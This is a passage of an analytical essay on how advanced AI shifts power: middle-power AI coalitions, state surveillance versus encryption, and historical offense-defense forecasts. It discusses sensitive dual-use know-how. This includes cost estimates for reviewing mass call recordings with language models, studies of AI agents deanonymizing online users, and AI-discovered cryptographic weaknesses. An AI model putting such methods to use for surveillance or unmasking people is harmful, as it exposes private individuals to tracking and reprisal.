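*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Adrien Abecassis, Jonathan Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a larger project. Its main argument is that training a model costs the same however many countries use it. It projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it $20.6 billion, which is too much for most countries but affordable for a group. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American companies years ago and may not want to return.

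By their own count, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, while the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them, or 7 percent as much. Real middle powers are therefore much weaker than the ten allies in the opening example, and pooling what they already have would leave them far behind the United States. The EU's five planned "gigafactories" would each add more than 100,000 chips by 2027, but American companies are also building more capacity.

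Leicht estimates that reaching the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years, of which a single training run is only a small part. Millions of chips for experiments and for running the project's own AI agents would cost $275 to $300 billion, and staff would cost about $65 billion. Subsidies and payments to keep voters from turning against the project would cost about $80 billion. Leicht warns that some of these figures could be far off. If the EU, Canada and Australia shared the cost, it would be roughly half a percent of their combined output each year. That is affordable, but he doubts their governments will agree to it.

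### Can a coalition buy what none of its members has?

Pooled money can buy a capability that no member could afford alone. European governments did this with Airbus, which became a rival to Boeing. But Boeing couldn't stop Airbus from buying aluminum, whereas the United States can restrict sales of the chips that a rival AI project needs. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American companies. A coalition could instead join the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership that would pool funds for the most advanced data centers. Joining would make chips easier to get, but it wouldn't protect members from the United States.

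Leicht's solution is a "coercion shield": if the United States stopped selling chips to the project, members would stop supplying the machines and materials that American chip companies need. He expects Nvidia to lobby for continued sales, both to keep its supplies and to gain a large customer. The demand is modest, since the United States would only have to keep selling. But the threat would depend heavily on Dutch chip-printing machines, so the United States could focus its pressure and offers on the Dutch government.

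Restrictions on the use of existing models could slow the project too. AI agents now do much of the work in leading laboratories, and a new project would have to rent them from its competitors until it had built its own. Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

Leicht concludes that a coalition should aim for the frontier or not build a model. He argues that if the United States cuts off access to the best AI, a model that lags behind won't be enough, and if access continues, countries can import American models. This choice is too strict, because a cutoff can be temporary or cover only some models, and a model several months behind can still find many dangerous flaws and give customers an alternative. Leicht grants that such models slightly weaken American leverage.

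*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), which Winter-Levy wrote with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, argues that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast AI is improving and how much better the best models are than cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the essay argues, the best option for some countries may be to control something the leader needs. If the gap is small, they have less reason to pay for a frontier model. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency."

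A coalition may defend itself better by securing the software its members share than by trying to match the leader's AI. At $10 million per program, thorough audits of the thousand programs members depend on most would cost $10 billion, or 2 percent of Leicht's budget. The coalition could run the audits on chips it already owns, using open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. The audits would still miss any flaws that only the leader's AI can find, so members would need to keep their most important systems off the internet or find a way to deter attacks.

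## Does AI favor the state or the citizen in surveillance?

AI favors the state in most kinds of surveillance, because it makes recordings and records much cheaper to analyze. Encryption is the main exception. In surveillance, the state is the attacker because it tries to learn what people want to keep private, and the citizen is the defender. These labels don't imply that the state is in the wrong, since it may be looking for a murderer. A government can gain this advantage over its own people even if its AI is well behind the best.

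### Why encryption is a cheap defense

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of random bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker with no better method has to try them one at a time, which is called a brute-force search. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the user.

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A billion computers that each tried a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all. One more bit would double that to 22 billion. If a state had a thousand times as much computing power, its citizens could cancel that advantage by adding ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, canceling an *L*-fold lead takes log₂ *L* more bits. If the outcome depended instead on the ratio of the two sides' spending, citizens would have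 to spend a thousand times more to cancel the same advantage.

### Ways around encryption

A state rarely needs to break encryption, because it can read a message on the phone of whoever writes or receives it, for example by hacking the phone. In 2016, *The New York Times* reported that the Israeli spyware company NSO Group charged $650,000 to hack ten phones, plus a $500,000 setup fee. At $65,000 each, hacking a million phones would cost $65 billion. Encryption therefore gives little protection to someone the state badly wants to watch, but it makes watching everybody very expensive. AI that finds software flaws could lower the price.

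States can also use metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. Encrypting what people say usually leaves much of this exposed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mobile phone records in which four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of people.

A third method is to order someone to provide access. British courts can jail people who refuse to hand over a password. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain after the government reportedly ordered it to provide a way in. This limited who could use the encryption without making it any weaker.

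Software on the phone can check messages or photos before encrypting them. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to scan for known images of child abuse this way, but dropped it the next year after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material. Such scanning could find serious crimes without giving anyone a key to decrypt messages. But it would also make mass surveillance cheap for governments again, because citizens' own phones would do the scanning.

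### Can AI break the encryption itself?

AI has started to find weaknesses in cryptography, though it hasn't publicly broken any widely used system. Public-key cryptography, which lets two devices agree on a secret key without prior contact, is the most exposed. It relies on mathematical problems whose structure gives attackers more to exploit than a random key does. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind the older systems, RSA and elliptic curves. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore approved replacements based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

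On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its AI, that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. As a simplified illustration, suppose the work for a problem of size *n* is *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 then multiplies the work by about 130,000. If the work were 2ⁿ, the same change would multiply it by 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Enlarging a lattice may therefore add far less protection than cryptographers expected, which threatens the feature that lets encryption protect data with little computation.

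Current keys are safe from this attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of NIST's two lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether improvements will ever threaten practical systems. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining methods based on different mathematics. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organizations to switch faster. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) advises those already using the new standards to do nothing for now, because rushing to change keys could introduce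 mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

Separate discoveries of weaknesses in cryptography may matter more. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the US government but did not name the affected systems. US officials said the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from official guidance that someone may have found an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Few people outside the companies and the government can check this.

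If he is right, many private messages still have a second layer of protection. Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM alongside elliptic curves, so an eavesdropper would have to break both. Older messages are more exposed. The National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Switching to better encryption won't protect messages that have already been recorded.

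These discoveries could also give one state an advantage over everyone else. The NSA protects American networks, but it also breaks codes and eavesdrops. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said the agency was considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery by AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The case for secrecy is that publishing a weakness before people can replace the affected systems would help criminals and spies. But secrecy also lets the NSA use the weakness in the meantime, while citizens who don't know about it can't defend themselves. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak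 publicly.

### The cost of listening to a million hours of speech

Long before modern AI, phones, cameras and payment systems made data easy to collect, but they produced far more than any agency could examine, so states had to choose whom to watch. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of 16 million, and still relied heavily on informers.

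Suppose a government has recorded one million hours of phone calls. Paying people $20 an hour to listen to them all at normal speed would cost $20 million and take 500 full-time listeners one year.

The recordings have to be transcribed before a language model can summarize them. At $0.36 an hour, OpenAI's 2023 price for its Whisper transcription service, transcribing a million hours would cost $360,000. Today's price is probably lower. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute is about 12,000 tokens, so a million hours is about 12 billion tokens. The second and third rows below use the token prices that overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026) lists for December 6, and assume that the model writes a 200-token summary of each hour.

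| Who reviews the recordings | Transcription | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People paid $20 an hour | None | $20 million | $20 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol Pro, a new OpenAI model | $360,000 | $26,000 | $386,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model | $360,000 | About $400 | About $360,000 |

The strong model costs about a fiftieth as much as the listeners, and nearly all of that is for transcription. Emails and text messages don't need to be transcribed, so a government could use the model to review the same number of written words for $26,000.

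False alarms add to the cost. Suppose 100 of the million recordings contain evidence of a serious crime, and the model catches 90 of them but also flags 1 percent of the innocent ones. It would flag about 10,090 recordings, and fewer than one in a hundred of those would contain such evidence. Having people check them all would cost another $200,000. That is still cheap, but a police force would have to be careful enough to do it, and a government that only wants to frighten its critics could skip the checking.

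Besides costing money, human listeners can limit a state's surveillance by refusing orders, warning a friend or talking to a journalist. A state that replaces 500 listeners with software and a few reviewers has far fewer people who might do any of these things.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best-known evidence that AI helps a state control its people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared almost three million government purchasing contracts with records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after an incident in their area.

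To test whether facial recognition reduced protests, the economists looked at how protests responded to the weather. Good weather usually brings more people out to protest, but it had a weaker effect in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of protest rates, because governments don't control the weather. It is still indirect, since places that bought the software may have tightened control in other ways at the same time.

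The purchases also strengthened the industry. Companies that won these contracts produced about 49 percent more software in the following two years, some of it for ordinary customers. In a later paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. A state can therefore buy these tools without developing them.

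Surveillance cameras did not prevent people in many Chinese cities from protesting against COVID-19 restrictions in November 2022. Police reportedly traced participants afterward through phone data and facial recognition, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance makes it easier to punish protesters one by one, so it deters people less when a crowd is large and forms quickly.

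### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Many people have relied on false names online because finding out who they were took a skilled investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this work, using 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the direct identifiers and asked an agent to find out who each person was by searching the web. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

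At those rates, a government could investigate 100,000 accounts for at most $400,000. It would name about 67,000 people correctly and accuse about 7,400 of writing things they didn't write. Real results would probably be worse, since people who publish their identity tend to be less careful about what else they reveal.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two of a person's film ratings, with some of the scores and dates slightly altered, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users had made them. GPT-5 was right 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 percent for a method that specialists had designed for the task. Claude 4.5 was right only 53.3 percent of the time with two ratings, but both models were right more than 97 percent of the time with eight. In a harder test, an agent worked from 40 old search histories with no list of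 candidates and identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm.

Each additional post helps an attacker identify its author. When Lermen and colleagues compared people's comments across film forums, they matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned at least ten. Adding a bit to an encryption key, by contrast, helps the defender.

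Removing names from a text isn't enough to protect its author. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people and tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could identify them. The best five each identified 47 to 48 percent of the people, and two of those five used open-weight models. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of the interviews whose subjects AI had identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3 percent of them.

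Because open models do about as well as closed ones, a stalker or a small-town police department could use this power too, not just whoever leads in AI. The best model may still have an edge in some cases. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 unpublished words while two rival models guessed other writers. The state's larger advantage is its data. It can compare an anonymous post with tax files, border crossings and phone locations that a stalker can't see.

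### Defenses that expire

Citizens can also use AI to hide. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer doesn't have to send private questions to a company that might keep them or be forced to hand them over. Sending them through an intermediary is less secure. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes how a provider could compare the writing in anonymous prompts with its registered users' writing. A local model can also disguise a text before its author publishes it. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) proposes guiding the rewriting with an AI's own reasoning about who wrote the text. Wen and Li found that replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

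Hiding from cameras is hard. In 2020, researchers designed a T-shirt whose printed pattern stopped one widely used program from detecting its wearer about 57 percent of the time. But a camera takes many pictures, and detecting the wearer in one of them may be enough. The pattern also exploited weaknesses specific to that program, so a newer program trained on pictures of such shirts could learn to detect the people wearing them.

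Some facial-recognition companies adapted to masks within months. In July 2020, NIST tested programs from before the pandemic, and even the best failed to match about 5 percent of faces with digitally added masks, compared with 0.3 percent of uncovered faces, while many did far worse. By November, some companies had cut their error rates on masked faces by up to a factor of ten.

Fawkes, a program also from 2020, makes small changes to people's pictures so that facial-recognition systems trained on them learn the wrong features. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a person has to choose the changes once, when posting the picture, while anyone who collects it can keep it and wait for a better system. The changes therefore have to work against every system anyone later uses on the picture.

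Encryption faces the same test, since states can store messages too, but it has a much better record. It depends on a mathematical problem that researchers have tried for decades to solve, rather than on a flaw in one company's software that the company can correct. AES, a standard cipher, dates from 2001. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced an improved attack on it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack covers only seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and is still impractical.

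The security of newer systems is less certain. According to CyberScoop, the same announcement described an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. For comparison, the billion computers that would need 11 billion years to try every 128-bit key could try every 64-bit key in about a fiftieth of a second. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its strength but remove much of its appeal. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so finding the weakness did no harm.

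### Filming officials and leaking files

Citizens can also watch the state. In 2020, a teenager in Minneapolis filmed a police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police had first described the death as a medical incident, and the video helped convict the officer of murder. AI can strengthen this kind of scrutiny. That same year, a Belarusian programmer living abroad demonstrated software that he said could identify masked riot police from the visible parts of their faces. But convincing fake videos may make real ones easier to deny, and a video leads to punishment only if some institution is willing to act on it.

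Cheap AI analysis helps people who obtain large leaks. More than 370 journalists worked for about a year on the Panama Papers, 11.5 million files from a law firm that set up offshore companies. If each file averaged 1,000 tokens, GPT-6.2 Sol Pro could read them all for about $23,000, though journalists would still have to verify its findings. But the state can use similar tools to work out who leaked the files.

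### When one side writes the law

A government that surveils its citizens can also outlaw their defenses, whereas a defender in war can usually buy any weapons it can afford. Hong Kong's government banned masks at protests in October 2019. A court struck down much of the ban the next month, but the city's highest court upheld it in December 2020. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict the export and use of strong encryption but eventually gave up. Encryption is harder to ban than masks because banks, companies and the government itself depend on it.

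Citizens can't deter surveillance by threatening to retaliate in kind, as a weaker country may deter a stronger one with a few missiles that would survive an attack. A person whose phone the police have searched can't search the officers' phones. In a democracy, citizens can sue, vote and campaign instead. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, a federal appeals court ruled the program illegal and Congress ended it in 2015. Without the leak, few people outside the government would have known to object.

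Courts can also restore some of the surveillance costs that AI removes. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past phone locations. If each warrant takes five hours of work at $50 an hour, the warrants to track a million people would cost $250 million, however cheap the software became. Judges could also refuse most of the requests.

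Such rules protect people only if the state can't get the same data another way. American agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

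## Can anyone predict how AI will shift the balance?

Nobody has shown that they can reliably predict how AI will shift the offense-defense balance. People have sometimes foreseen what a weapon would do, but have been worse at judging how much it would matter. Mistaken forecasts can affect who holds power even when the technology doesn't, because governments act on what they expect. Three famous forecasts overestimated what attackers could achieve.

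### The faith in attack before 1914

Before the First World War, many European leaders expected attackers to win quickly. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) collects their statements. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, predicted a "brief storm." A member of the French parliament said the first great battle would decide the whole war. A British general was certain attacking would bring victory, "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens."

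On August 22, 1914, about 27,000 French soldiers died, many of them while attacking. By the end of the year, the armies in the west had dug trenches, and the front barely moved for the next three years. Armies advanced much farther in the east, where they had fewer troops per mile of front.

Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, and Van Evera argued that the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had already shown this. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, thought that better guns helped attackers and offered a calculation to prove it. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires one bullet a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets each minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten, the difference is 10,000.

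Foch's arithmetic is correct but leaves out the trenches. Suppose one bullet in 100 hits a man crossing open ground, one in 1,000 hits a man in a trench, and the crossing takes five minutes. If each man fires one bullet a minute, the attackers lose about 50 men and the defenders about 10. At ten bullets a minute, the attackers lose about 500 and the defenders about 100, so faster guns have made attacking far deadlier for the attackers.

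The political scientist Jack Snyder traced the mistake partly to the interests of armies. He argued that generals favor offensive plans because attacking lets them choose the time and place of battle, and because it justifies larger budgets and more independence from politicians. Companies that sell protection against AI attacks have a similar interest in predicting them.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues from newer historical research that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. Helmuth von Moltke, who commanded the German army in 1914, had told the Kaiser years earlier to expect a long and weary struggle. If Lieber is right, the German case is poor evidence that experts misread new technology. The French case is still good evidence, since France planned to attack and suffered terribly when it did. The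 dispute also shows that what leaders say in public about a weapon may differ from what they expect.

### The bomber will always get through

In 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned Parliament that "the bomber will always get through." *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), describes how planners estimated the casualties from bombing. In the First World War, sixteen night raids on London had caused about 52 casualties per ton of bombs, and two day raids had caused 121. In 1924, the Air Staff settled on 50 casualties per ton and estimated that an enemy might drop 100 tons on the first day. By 1937, its estimate for the first day had risen to as much as 3,500 tons.

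Officials estimated casualties by multiplying each new figure for bomb tonnage by 50. By 1937, most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the 50 came from, according to *The Expected Consequences*, the next chapter of Titmuss's history. One committee assumed that an attack lasting 60 days might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. In April 1939, the Ministry of Health sent out a million burial forms. A group of leading psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

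| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Bombs dropped on London by aircraft | Almost 10,000 tons in two weeks | Less than that in the whole war |

The casualty rate was the larger error. At 50 casualties per ton, a forecast of 1.8 million casualties implies 36,000 tons of bombs. Germany dropped nearly twice that on Britain during the war, about 71,000 tons. It caused about 295,000 casualties, a sixth of the forecast. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss credited part of the difference to the government's protective measures. He also blamed planners for relying on a few old raids and doing little research on what bombs do.

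But they underestimated how many homes each ton of bombs would damage. For every civilian killed, 35 were bombed out of their homes. The government had prepared for mass graves and did not expect so many people to need shelter.

Baldwin's own statement was partly right. In daylight, radar and fighter planes inflicted losses too heavy for Germany to continue its raids, but at night most bombers did get through. Later bombing also came closer to the forecasts. In March 1945, American planes dropped roughly 1,700 tons of firebombs on Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people, or about 60 per ton, more than twice the highest rate British planners had used. How many people a ton of bombs kills depends on what the bombs contain, how the city is built and how well its people can shelter, so no single figure could have been right for both cities.

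The forecast gave Germany influence over Britain before Germany had dropped any bombs there. Churchill later wrote that ministers considering a quarrel with Hitler had to picture London in ruins and its people dying in huge numbers. A leader in AI could gain influence the same way if its rivals overestimated what its systems could do.

### A cyber Pearl Harbor

The third warning came from the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta (2012), in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, a speech to business executives in New York. He described attackers derailing trains, contaminating water supplies and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country. He warned that an attack could be as destructive as those of September 11, 2001, and amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor," Security Magazine reported.

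No cyberattack in the following decade came close. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, but only for a few hours. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost companies around the world billions of dollars but did not destroy a city's infrastructure.

Two skeptics had given reasons to expect this. Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war must be violent, political and meant to force an opponent to do something. He found that no cyberattack had met all three conditions, and that the known cases were sabotage, spying or subversion. Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that most damage from hacking is temporary, so it achieves little unless soldiers exploit it. For example, Japan bombed Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while it seized territory in Asia. If hackers disabled a fleet for a week without an invasion to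 follow, the fleet would be back in service with little changed.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a good test of Gartzke's argument because Russia had soldiers ready to exploit the damage from cyberattacks. On the morning of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, which disrupted Ukrainian communications and cut the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines. But Ukraine found other ways to communicate, moved government data to servers abroad and got help from foreign technology companies. To shut down Ukraine's power stations that autumn, Russia mostly used missiles and drones.

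The skeptics were therefore right about the period they studied. But their predictions partly depended on how much skilled work a destructive cyberattack took, and AI is making that work cheaper. Their argument that hacking alone can't hold territory doesn't depend on the cost of labor, so it is more likely to remain true.

### Can anyone measure the balance apart from skill?

Some scholars think forecasts fail because technology has no offense-defense balance of its own. Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that the way armies use their weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. At the Somme in 1916, British forces advanced about six miles in four and a half months. In March 1918, German forces advanced about 40 miles in roughly two weeks, although both sides still relied mainly on artillery and machine guns. The Germans had learned to use short, surprise bombardments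 and small groups that moved from cover to cover, while the British had crowded too many troops near the front.

Lieber reached a similar conclusion about technology in *War and the Engineers* (2005), which covers railways, modern guns, tanks and nuclear weapons. Prussia used railways to gather its armies faster than its enemies did, and it beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866. Scholars had nonetheless often classed railways as defensive, because a retreating army can tear up the tracks and bring in reserves behind its own lines.

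Rebecca Slayton applied this kind of argument to hacking in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). She argued that the main cost of a cyber operation is the skill an organization needs to manage complicated technology, so the balance exists only between particular organizations with particular goals. She estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She also estimated that each side valued the stakes at about a hundred times what it spent, so neither had much reason to care about the cost ratio.

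Glaser and Kaufmann had already proposed measuring the balance by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can, and treating differences in skill separately. Suppose an attacker must spend three times as much as the defender to win when both sides use the best tactics. If a badly led defender loses to an attacker that spends only 1.5 times as much, the balance is still three to one, and the defender lost because it lacked skill.

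This solves the definition problem but makes forecasting harder. Predicting the balance for a new weapon requires knowing the best way to use it, and armies needed most of the First World War to work that out for machine guns and artillery. AI could speed this up by testing millions of tactics in simulations. But a simulation's results depend on its assumptions, and one that assumed 50 casualties per ton would have repeated the planners' mistake.

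AI also makes it harder to separate technology from skill. When people supplied the skill to plan an attack, an analyst could ask what a weapon would do if both sides were equally skilled. If an AI system supplies both the weapon and the skill, a better model changes both at once. A country with better AI could then have an advantage even if its rivals owned identical drones and computers.

### Tabarrok's case that the balance rarely changes

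Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, read the record more optimistically. His main evidence is the share of the world's people who died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. That share fluctuates but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without hackers taking over the world, and reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok concluded that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to be different.

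He suggested that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend. If a new missile makes it easier to seize a town, it also makes it easier for the previous owner to take the town back.

An economic argument supports the same conclusion. Suppose $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The carrier's owner will buy a countermeasure if it costs less than losing the whole fleet. It may use jammers or drones of its own, or keep its ships farther from shore. The price of the best countermeasure therefore limits how much damage the new weapon does, and valuable targets justify the most spending on protection.

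This is a good reason to doubt forecasts in which attackers improve and nobody responds. But the balance can shift a great deal even if losses stay stable, as the argument predicts. If protecting the carriers costs $4 billion, an attacker with cheap drones has imposed a huge cost even if no ship ever sinks. A rich navy can afford this, but a poor one may have to give up its ships. The argument also assumes that a countermeasure exists and that the defender can get it in time. One of Tabarrok's commenters said the question is how long the adjustment takes and what happens in the meantime.

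### Why deaths are a poor measure

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in war don't measure the balance. Strong defenses can make wars longer and deadlier, as they did in the First World War. Easy conquest can cause very few deaths. The Soviet Union annexed the three Baltic states in 1940 with almost no fighting, so the annexation would hardly show on Tabarrok's graph.

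The reply suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1 percent. Territory is a closer measure of who holds power, but many things besides attack helped states grow, such as farming, writing and trade.

The graph's logarithmic scale also makes large changes look small. The step from 1 death per 100,000 people to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, but with today's population of about eight billion, the first would mean 720,000 more deaths a year and the second 7.2 million. According to the reply, wars killing more than 100 people per 100,000 were unknown before 1600 and happened several times a century afterward. A commenter offered a different explanation, that wars used to be local and now involve much of the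 world at once. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5 percent of the local population, but it hardly affected the global death rate.

A long-run average also doesn't show what happens to the losers. An attacker who has the advantage for only five years may have enough time to conquer a neighbor, and a later return to the normal balance wouldn't undo the conquest.

Other replies concerned actors who have nothing to defend. Wei Dai pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen isn't also a defender. The writer gwern added that governments could have built nuclear weapons far more destructive than any that exist, but had no sane use for them. At most about ten governments have ever had that choice, so the absence of such weapons is little evidence of what would happen if thousands of people had it.

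Past stability may also have depended on slow change. A commenter called finm suggested that faster technology could favor attackers if some part of defense can't speed up. Suppose attackers need 60 days to exploit a flaw, while defenders need 20 days to write a fix and their managers need 10 more to approve it. The fix arrives 30 days before the attack. If AI makes everything except the approval ten times faster, the attack takes 6 days and the fix takes 12, so the fix arrives 6 days late even though both sides got the same technology.

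Tabarrok's evidence is useful against the claim that each new technology throws the world into chaos. It is much less useful for judging whether one state could use AI to dominate others, because his graph doesn't include who won.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some forecasts fail because people act on them. In 1934, an Air Ministry official, A. P. Rowe, reviewed the ministry's files on air defense and warned that Britain would probably lose any war that began within ten years unless science found a new way to stop bombers. His warning helped lead the ministry to set up a scientific committee, and early in 1935 researchers showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft. By 1940, a chain of radar stations was guiding British fighters toward German planes, and this defense prevented the defeat Rowe had feared.

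Not every failed warning deserves this credit. Shelters and evacuation saved many lives in the Blitz, but Titmuss thought the gap between the forecast and actual casualty rates was too wide to be explained by technical factors alone, and he listed poor research and exaggerated fears among its causes. Someone who predicts an AI disaster that never happens can always claim to have prevented it. That claim is believable only if the warning led to a specific defense that demonstrably stopped attacks, as radar did.

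Wrong forecasts can also make bad outcomes more likely. Van Evera argued that the prewar belief that attackers had the advantage was a main cause of the First World War, because it led governments to mobilize early and strike first.

The three famous failures aren't a fair sample either, because dramatic mistakes make better stories than successful predictions, which often look obvious afterward. Suppose people made 100 forecasts about new weapons, and half came true. If historians wrote about 40 of the failures and only 10 of the successes, a reader would conclude that 80 percent of such forecasts fail.

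Some people have foreseen major shifts. Jan Bloch, a Polish railway financier, argued in the 1890s that modern rifles and artillery would force armies into trenches and turn a great war into a long stalemate that exhausted whole societies. He was wrong to hope that governments would therefore see war as impossible. In March 1940, five years before anyone had an atomic bomb, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a secret memorandum explaining how to build one. They predicted that no shelter would protect people from it on a large scale, and that the best response would be deterrence by punishment, which meant threatening the enemy with a similar bomb. They greatly underestimated the uranium required, thinking that about one kilogram might be enough. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64.

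Bloch and the two physicists each reasoned from a physical feature of a weapon that tactics couldn't easily change. A man who stands up in front of fast, accurate rifles is likely to be shot, and no ordinary building survives a nuclear explosion nearby. Forecasts about AI may be most reliable when they rest on similar limits, such as the size of an encryption key or the time a factory needs to make a billion doses of vaccine. They are less reliable when they depend on how armies, companies or voters will respond.

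### Too much faith in defense

People can also expect too much from defense. France concluded from the First World War that a well-prepared defender would have time to stop an invasion, but Germany defeated it in six weeks in 1940. A critic of programs like Buterin's warns of a "cult of the defensive" among people who worry about AI and engineered disease. The critic says they expect new protective technology to make attacks so difficult that diplomacy, alliances and institutions matter much less.

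The critic's main point is that better protection in one conflict can increase the danger in another. For example, a government might not use a contagious pathogen for fear of infecting its own people. If it developed a vaccine and gave it only to them, releasing the pathogen would be less risky for the government and therefore more attractive.

The balance can also depend on who attacks. Suppose country B is much better defended than country A. A would have to spend three times as much as B to invade B, while B would need only a sixth of A's spending to invade A. If A then halves the cost of defending itself, B still needs only a third of A's spending. A program that greatly helped defenders could therefore leave A almost as exposed as before.

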